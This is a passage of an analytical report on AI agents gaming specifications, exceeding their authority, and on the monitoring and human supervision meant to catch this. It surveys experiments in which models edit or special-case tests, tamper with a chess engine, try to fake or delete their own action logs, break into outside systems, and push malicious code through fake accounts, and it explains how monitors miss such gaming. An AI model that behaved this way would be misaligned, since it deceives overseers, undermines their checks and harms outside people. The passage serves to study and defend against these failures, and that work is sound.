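In METR's experiments, somebody had to decide whether each suspicious run counted as gaming. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of that work by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to change the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. A model that passed the tests had almost certainly broken these rules.

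The experiment used 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from large software projects, each with two kinds of altered test. When a single expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the short problems and 76% of the larger tasks. When the tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the larger tasks. Some passes came from editing the tests. In others, the code recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or counted its calls and changed its answer accordingly.

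Other experiments found gaming outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), including a sales job in which valid sales could not meet the quota and a customer service job in which a model could withhold the feedback link from angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 gamed them most often and the two Claude models least often.

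In a chess experiment by the research group Palisade, models had to beat a far stronger engine. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

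According to Faisal, the tracker counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. Under the six questions, the third may be overstepping authority rather than specification gaming, so the tracker's rates probably combine the two. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Whether that is gaming depends on what the agent's instructions allowed.

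The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of models near the top could easily change. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Comparing percentages across these experiments makes little sense. The altered tests measure what a model does when no honest solution exists, which may be uncommon in real work. If one real task in 50 has a faulty test, and an agent games half of those, it games 1% of its tasks. The newest models also do much better on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks than o3 and GPT-5 did on the harsher tests of 2025, but no test in this group covers both generations.

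### Training, effort and repeated attempts

Some of these results fit the expectation that more search finds more ways to game a specification. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by a relative 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

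Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate of gaming from 33% to 38%, while honest performance on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

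More search seems to increase gaming, though far less steeply than in the invented example. One reason may be that models do not submit every exploit they find.

### Gaming, misunderstanding and lack of skill

An agent that misreads its task can produce the same output as one that games it. Programmers often treat tests as an accurate description of what a program should do, so a model might satisfy a faulty test in good faith. But good faith is a hard explanation to accept for some submissions, such as one in which GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text so that it could match two contradictory answers.

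METR excluded one task because it could not tell whether models that used forbidden operations were gaming the task or had forgotten the rule. In another task, the agent wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR still counted these runs as gaming.

Lack of skill is an even weaker explanation for specification gaming. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study, weaker models sometimes made too little progress to reach the loophole. Zhong and colleagues found that models gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original task was easier, the opposite of what they had expected.

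An evaluator can distinguish misunderstanding, lack of skill and specification gaming by changing one thing at a time. If a clearer instruction stops the behaviour, the agent probably misunderstood. If the work is equally poor when no loophole exists, the agent probably lacks the skill. If the agent can do the task honestly, has clear instructions and still takes the loophole, it is gaming the specification. These tests need many runs, because the same model may behave differently each time.

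METR also asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. It reliably answered "yes" on some other tasks, so its answers seem to be informative, not just what it would say about any plan it had to defend. The result shows that o3 could recognize the conduct as unwanted when asked, but not that this judgement played a part when it wrote the code.

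People paid to attempt METR's tasks had a financial reason to cheat, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in this way. This suggests the instructions were clear enough for people. But people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

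### Whether plain instructions help

If models can recognize gaming, telling them not to do it might be enough to prevent it, and sometimes it nearly is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, each solved by finding a hidden string of text, and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure greatly reduced cheating.

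The table shows the effect of instructions in several experiments.

| Experiment | Instruction | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3, one research task | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5, short problems | Stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5, large projects | Stop and report faulty tests | 66% | 54% |
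| Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | Stop and report faulty tests | 55% | 50% |
| Kouremetis, 22 models, hacking exercises | Avoid listed methods or fail | 33.0% | 8.5% |

METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three runs and could easily be chance. But the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. Even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 gamed it in 14 of 20 runs.

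In Kouremetis's experiment, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test. Some of the original web searches may have been misunderstandings, since the first prompt did not forbid them.

Offering a model an acceptable way to give up can work better than prohibiting gaming. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help. Gaming dropped from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. This safeguard is easy to add, but it requires someone to answer the requests and a scoring method that does not count each one as a failure.

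Instructions against specification gaming work best when they name the exact exploit, but a supervisor can seldom do this in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a test of whether warning an agent about known exploits also prevents it from using exploits the prompt doesn't mention. The test plants loopholes in computer tasks and records when an agent uses them.

### Finding what the score hides

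A monitor that sees only the score can catch specification gaming only when the score is implausibly high. METR found many cases in RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores, but this method didn't work for tasks where a legitimate solution can also get the highest possible score.

METR compared searching for high scores with having a language model read records of the runs. On one set of runs, the search found three cases and the model found four, including two that both found. If the methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which suggests that both missed one case beyond the five they found. These numbers are tiny, but they support using more than one method.

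**Hidden checks** measure the result in a way the agent cannot see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming almost never succeeded, but honest performance also fell because the models could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored that performance. The models could not edit the tests, but they could still write code that recognized a particular test.

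A reasonable compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others. The hidden tests' results must stay out of the agent's feedback, or they become part of the score it optimizes. The hidden tests must also check whether the agent's work achieves the task's purpose. For example, a test that only checks the format of a sales record would not detect an invalid sale.

Evaluators also have to look for cheating, as the US standards agency NIST advises. Kouremetis counted cheating in 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt, while an earlier NIST review found it in 0.3% of logs from a similar set of exercises. The figures cover different models and use different denominators, but the gap is large enough that a pass rate is hard to trust unless it has been checked for cheating.

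**Review by someone who knows the task's purpose** can catch problems that no test covers, but a reviewer who knows only that the tests passed adds almost nothing. METR's staff read the runs that their automatic methods had flagged. The review was easy when the model described its strategy, but otherwise it could require careful reading of the code and knowledge of the task.

Language models can do some of this reviewing. In ImpossibleBench, models that read records of the runs detected 86% to 89% of gaming on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects. In one missed case, the agent had to stop a database program from using outdated setting names. To satisfy a faulty test, it wrote code that gave the outdated names priority, and it justified this as "backward compatibility". The reviewing model accepted the explanation, although someone who knew why the team wanted the change would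 probably have objected.

Many models produce **written reasoning** before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models often state in this text that they intend to misbehave. They cite a 2025 OpenAI study in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught more misconduct than one that saw only actions.

METR tried the method with OpenAI's help. An automatic classifier scored 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, and METR's staff read the 15 it rated most suspicious. The classifier had accurately identified reasoning about gaming, even though the text was terse and often lacked complete sentences. This is good evidence that its highest scores were correct, but it provides much less evidence about how many cases the classifier missed, because METR received only ten of the other queries.

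Monitoring a model's written reasoning should work best for detecting complicated exploits. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues to the answers. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell that the model had used it. A simple exploit may need no written reasoning, so a monitor could miss it.

Using such a monitor to train a model is risky. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for gaming that the monitor detects can teach it to game in ways the monitor misses. The monitor can then become less informative while its results appear to improve. In a hypothetical case, a model games 100 tasks before training and the monitor catches 80. After training, the model games 30 and the monitor catches five. The supervisor sees a drop of 94%, but the true drop is 70%, and the number of undetected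 cases has risen from 20 to 25.

METR suggests fixing each loophole the monitor finds instead of penalizing the model. This takes more work, and a model that searches enough could still exploit the few loopholes that remain, but it keeps the monitor useful.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers could also lose readable reasoning by accident, through changes in training or new designs in which models reason without words. Outsiders already depend on developers for access to this reasoning, since most leading models show users only a summary or none of it.

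Any monitor also needs records that the agent cannot alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions because they wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task as intended.

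### Weapons, markets and the rogue drone

There is very little public evidence of specification gaming in weapons or trading. This does not show that it is rare, because armed forces and trading firms have little reason to publish such cases, and some may never notice them.

A trading program could game its score. Suppose a firm judges a selling program by how close its price comes to the average price of all trades in the same hour. The program makes 90% of the trades and sells at $9, while everyone else sells at $10. The average is $9.10, so the program appears to have lost ten cents a share when it has lost a dollar. A program that learned from this score could learn to make larger and larger trades, because they would pull the average towards its own price.

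The best-known example involving weapons is hypothetical. In 2023 a US Air Force officer described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for forbidding some of the strikes. Many news outlets reported this as a real test, but the officer later called it a thought experiment. Such a scoring system could reward an attack on the operator, but the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how likely one would be to do so. Theorists study a related problem, whether an agent has a reason to let people switch it off, in a model called the off-switch game.

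### When the agent seems to be succeeding

As with a stale order, an emergency stop does little good while the agent seems to be doing its job well. By the time a customer or an auditor finds the problem, the agent may have finished the task and started many others.

Suppose a coding agent completes 20 changes a day and games 4% of them, and nobody notices for 30 days. Stopping the agent at that point prevents further damage, but about 24 of the 600 changes already in the product are gamed.

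A rollback would return the product to a version that someone had verified without relying on the agent's score. It would remove all 24 gamed changes, along with 576 honest ones and anything people had since built on them. Re-evaluation would keep the changes at first, check each one by a different method and reverse only those that fail. If that method detects 60% of gaming, it would find about 14 of the 24 and leave ten. Adding an equally effective method would reduce that to about four if the two failed independently, though two methods seldom do. A rollback may be justified for a payroll system but almost certainly isn't for a website's colour scheme.

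People also have to revisit decisions that relied on the score. METR removes the successful gaming it finds from its measurements of what models can do. The models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of the exercises under the ordinary prompt but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times too high. A company that chose a model on pass rates alone would need to compare the candidates again.

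None of this can undo harm outside the task. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI could discard the scores, but that would not reverse a break-in at another company.

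## Experiments on agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also go wrong while pursuing exactly the goal its owner set. Suppose a manager asks an assistant for last month's sales figures, and the assistant gets them by logging in with a colleague's password. The figures are correct and arrive on time, but the manager never meant the assistant to use the password. An agent that oversteps its authority may deliver a good result by means it had no permission to use, whereas in specification gaming the result defeats the owner's purpose.

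Sometimes the agent breaks an explicit prohibition, such as an instruction not to contact customers. More often the limit is only implied. Nobody tells an assistant not to read other people's payslips, because any employee would know not to. An administrator may also grant permission by mistake, for example by giving an agent a login for reading one table without noticing that the same login can delete the whole database. The computer would then record a deletion as authorized, although nobody had decided to allow it. All of these count as overstepping, because the fifth of the six questions concerns what the responsible people permitted, not what the computer accepted. Mistaken permissions are harder to detect than breaches of a written prohibition, which a program can enforce, because an access log shows nothing unusual about a login that works.

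### Harmless instructions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often computer-use agents, which operate ordinary applications much as a person would, break implied limits. They define unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that departs from the user's intent and arises from harmless instructions in a harmless setting, with no attacker involved. In their main example, a user wants a restricted account for remote logins. The agent should change the settings for that account only, but it turns on password logins for the whole computer, which makes every account easier to break into.

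Jones and colleagues count only goal-directed harm, in which the agent takes coordinated steps towards a harmful outcome, as when it plans the change to the whole computer and carries it out. The agent need not be malicious. The one in the example had misread an ambiguous request and thought the change was required. The definition excludes mistakes due to limited ability. For example, an agent trying to save a file might click "Delete" because it has misjudged where the button is, which a more capable agent would probably not do. To tell such mistakes from goal-directed harm, the researchers mostly rely on the agent's written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide. One of their agents, OpenAI's Operator, wrote no reasoning, so they had to judge it by its actions.

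The experiment started with 66 ordinary tasks. For each, a language model proposed plausible harms and small wording changes that might make them more likely, which gave 361 combinations. An agent then attempted the reworded task, and another model checked a summary of its steps for harm. If the check found none, the instruction was reworded again, up to ten times. Three models screened each version and rejected any that sounded unrealistic or asked for the harm directly.

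| Agent | Harm in operating-system tasks | Harm in tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Each percentage is the share of combinations for which at least one of GPT-5's rewordings led to harm. These shares are far higher than the rate of harm a user would see in ordinary use, because the method keeps trying new wordings until one leads to harm. Repetition alone could explain part of them. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. But even if rewording makes no difference, a task that causes harm in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of passing that screening, and then a 65% chance of causing harm at least once in ten more runs.

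A second test gives better evidence about the wording. The researchers took 117 instructions that people had confirmed led to harm and ran each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. If all the instructions were equally risky, a single run would cause harm roughly 13% to 23% of the time, which is still a high rate for requests that look harmless.

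Three researchers also checked the automatic judgements, deciding by majority. They confirmed 79.5% of the harms they reviewed and agreed with 98% of the "no harm" verdicts. Applying the 79.5% confirmation rate to Haiku's 72.5% would reduce it to about 58%. Agents repeatedly caused harm by deleting too much when given vague requests to clean something up. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably preserve data, keep their changes narrow or use the least access a task needs unless told to.

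### Fake accounts in a British security test

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, affected people outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had to solve hacking challenges, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full capabilities.

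In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer objected, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and tried again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

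All the kinds of limit described above were involved. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with safety training needed to be told. The internet access was meant for downloads but also let an agent open accounts and post. Some instructions also mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with those instructions.

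### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If a false belief had caused the attack, the attack would be mainly a misidentification, and the remedy would be to give the model better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false belief was the cause in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an investigation for AISI.

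The researchers took the model's summary of its earlier work, from just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued the task with simulated tools that could not reach anyone. In a separate branch, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

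With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued to attack in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make overstepping authority the better main classification. Correct information changed the model's answers but not its conduct, while a prohibition usually changed its conduct. Three in 25 is still a high rate for an attack on a stranger, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The replays began when the attack was well under way, so they don't show whether the same facts would have had more effect at the start. They might have, since XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, which almost never stopped once they had begun.

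Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that allowed the task to continue. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants too. Motivated reasoning is a plausible explanation, though the researchers had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

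Such arguments could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

### Newer models and the conditions of the test

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges where the permitted routes had already failed. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

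The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could be hurt.

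A low rate in one test may not carry over to another. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm, but the gap between 0.3% in one and 30% in the other is a good reason not to treat either figure as the model's general rate of overstepping. Some models also held back for reasons that had little to do with authority. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier.

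Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The test conditions limit how far the incident generalizes. The public uses models with cyber safeguards on, and those might have blocked the malicious code. The agent was also assigned to break into something, so only the choice of target separated permitted from forbidden conduct. An agent that prepares invoices would have to depart much further from its assigned work to do the same thing.

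Internet access is a weaker reason for reassurance, since many ordinary agents have it. Cyber safeguards are also designed to detect hacking and would probably not flag an agent that used the wrong person's login to fetch a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of such conduct beyond AISI's setup, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems after testers had told them, incorrectly, that they had no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case as serious. That suggests such conduct is rare overall, but many of those runs probably offered no opportunity for it.

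### Whether agents wait for confirmation

Office work also has limits, such as requiring a signature before an irreversible step. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios with such limits. In one scenario, an agent had to prepare the next step for a building permit. It checked the records and saw that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. When a simulated user pressed it to hurry, it finalized the permit anyway, without the required confirmation from a supervisor.

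Each agent faced every scenario twice, once after being told that it was trusted to work independently and once after being warned that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. On average, 47.1% of episodes ended unsafely, and the rate exceeded 70% for several models. The warning reduced unsafe behavior for most kinds of risk.

The 47.1% covers five kinds of risk, only one of which is overstepping authority, so it is not the rate of failing to ask first. The same model, GPT-5.4, also helped write the scenarios, played the impatient user and served as the main judge, although other models and people checked its verdicts. The user in these scenarios wants the forbidden step, so the agent has to follow the organization's rules over the user's orders, which is harder than noticing a limit when nobody is pressing the agent to cross it.

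### Permissions the agent cannot argue with

Instructions reduced overstepping in both AISI's replays and Jia and colleagues' scenarios, but they depended on the agent to apply them. Enforcing permissions outside the model avoids that dependence. In the permit scenario, the software could have refused to finalize any permit without a recorded confirmation, however the agent interpreted the user's impatience.

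Permissions work best when they are granted for one task. The assistant that fetches sales figures could receive a login that reads one table and expires after an hour, and the software could reject any login it had not issued for that job. Granting access to a whole website is often too broad. Programmers download many tools from the site where Mythos 5 submitted its code, so a useful rule would let an agent download from the site but not open accounts or post there.

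An agent that needs to go beyond its authority should stop and ask. With approval at a change of scope, a person decides whether the agent may use a new system, affect new people or move from reading to deleting. An agent that runs 300 commands might need approval only twice, and a person is more likely to review two requests carefully than 300, because repeated requests cause approval fatigue.

An alert on the first use of a new login or system can catch actions that the grants failed to prevent. AISI discovered its incident similarly on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The conduct had begun on July 25, so an alert on an agent's first post to an outside site might have come up to three days earlier. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar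 incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. But an alert is too late if the first use does all the damage, as it did at PocketOS. For irreversible actions, the system has to hold the command until somebody approves it.

AISI is adopting several of these measures. It is adding fine-grained network controls to its hacking tests, requiring staff to justify internet access each time, and introducing monitors that can block an action during a test.

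None of this would reliably catch the error in Jones and colleagues' main example. The agent needed permission to change the remote-login settings, and both the correct change and the harmful one were in those settings. Preventing the error would require a tool that can edit only one account, or a review of the exact change before it takes effect.

### The cost of narrow permissions

It is hard to list an agent's permissions in advance, because an agent is useful for working out how to do a task itself, and nobody can predict every login and system it will need. Jones and colleagues make a related point about instructions, which is that a user cannot list every constraint in advance. Permissions partly avoid this problem, because a list of what one task requires is much shorter than a list of everything an agent should not do. The list of permissions will still sometimes be wrong, and then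 the work stops until somebody answers the agent's request for access.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the agent could damage. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the agent has to request more access, *c* the cost of each request, *p* the chance per task of a harmful overstep that the limit would prevent, and *H* the cost of that harm. Narrow permissions are worth having if

*p* × *H* > *q* × *c*

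Suppose the agent makes a request in one task out of five, each request costs $10 of somebody's time, and one task in 10,000 would otherwise end in a harmful overstep. The limit is worth its cost if the harm would exceed $20,000. It easily would if the agent damaged a company's live database, but not if it sorted a folder badly. If a request leaves the agent idle overnight and costs $100, the threshold rises to $200,000. The objection is therefore a good one against uniformly strict limits, but it is much weaker against strict limits on deletion, payment and contact with outsiders, combined with generous access to anything that people can easily undo.

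There is little direct evidence on how much narrow permissions reduce agents' usefulness in practice. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so at least one demanding user of agents found them workable. In AISI's incident, however, faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution and left an agent with no permitted way to finish, and Mythos 5 usually took the forbidden route. A limit stated only in instructions may therefore encourage agents to overstep it if it makes the task impossible.

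An enforced limit would block the forbidden route, but the agent might then look for others. It needs an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. For example, giving GPT-5 the option to ask for human help sharply reduced its gaming of impossible tests. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

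## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Recall signals, emergency stops and requests for approval all depend on a person who is paying attention and knows what to do. Researchers have studied two common ways supervisors fail. One is a failure of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The other is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. A biased supervisor may do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado.

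### A time budget for catching an error

A supervisor has to notice a sign of trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. The table compares two cases. In the fast one, a Patriot battery will fire at a friendly aircraft in 60 seconds unless its operator halts it, about as long as the Tornado crew had to decide. In the slow one, a coding agent's plan shows that it will delete the wrong database in 40 minutes, and the developer checks the screen every half hour. The times for the individual steps are invented.

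| Step | Patriot operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 seconds | Up to 30 minutes |
| Understand | 40 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Decide | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Act | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Total | 60 seconds | Up to 38 minutes |
| Time left | None | At least 2 minutes |

The operator spends most of the minute identifying the aircraft. If a display of expected friendly flights cut that step to 15 seconds, the operator would have 25 seconds to spare. The developer understands the problem quickly but may take half an hour to notice it, so an alarm would help more than a better display.

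Suppose the agent will delete the database in ten minutes instead of 40. The developer needs eight minutes to understand, decide and act, so they must look at the screen within the first two. If they look every 30 minutes, the chance of looking in time is 2 in 30, or about 7%. Looking every five minutes raises the chance to 40%.

A person supervising a long task may still get little warning before a harmful action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, but in early January one stretch in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Even in a stretch that long, the first sign of trouble may be the harmful command itself, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. An approval prompt removes this time limit because the agent waits for an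 answer, but the person still has to understand the request.

### Patriot crews before and after 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot crews' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of watching and that expecting it of them is unrealistic.

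The Army had made the job harder after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, when it came to trust the automatic mode, cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Training consisted largely of rote drills that prepared soldiers to pass certification but gave them little practice with ambiguous cases. According to the UK government's summary of the Tornado inquiry, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

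Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, which makes it less likely that his explanation of the accidents is hindsight. He adds that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than when or how often they will occur.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add an extra check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. By Hawley's account, when a false missile track appeared on April 2, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically, and the missile hit the F/A-18. This is hard to reconcile with the Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the operator approved the launch. If Hawley is right, the extra check failed because ordering the launchers to ready had the effect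 of ordering them to fire.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and it still held that authority when Hawley wrote. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

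A crew that distrusts the automation and intervenes too often could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, so Hawley does not conclude that people should approve every shot.

### Similar automation in the Army and the Navy

If the crews' mistakes came partly from how the Army ran Patriot, another organization might use similar equipment differently. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify a target automatically, recommend that a person engage it, or fire unless a person intervenes.

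Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system. The Navy leaves more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do this manually even when the Aegis combat system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training, staffing and doctrine can make automation bias more or less likely.

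This seems right, but the comparison cannot show how much difference they make, because each system has had only a few known disasters and a ship and a land battery face different threats. Differences in the equipment might also matter. Aegis crews can switch on automatic identification functions one at a time, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it.

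A sceptical crew can also make mistakes. Under extreme stress, the Vincennes crew misread correct data from Aegis. Under the same 1991 manual, sailors who are short of time and get no friendly reply are to assume that the contact is an enemy, so a Navy crew might have shot down the Tornado too.

### Experiments with wrong advice and dangerous commands

Experiments can separate the effect of bad advice from differences in equipment and organization. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The physicians had training in AI and could consult or ignore a language model's advice. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that each diagnosed six cases. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average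 accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors reduced accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the cases that contained them. But both groups had AI advice, so some of the gap could reflect the loss of useful help rather than doctors abandoning a diagnosis they would have got right alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger study of approval prompts, in which 1,053 paid professional testers completed coding sessions without knowing what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, and testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both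 would have stopped 943.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like declining vigilance, but part of it may arise because people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check.

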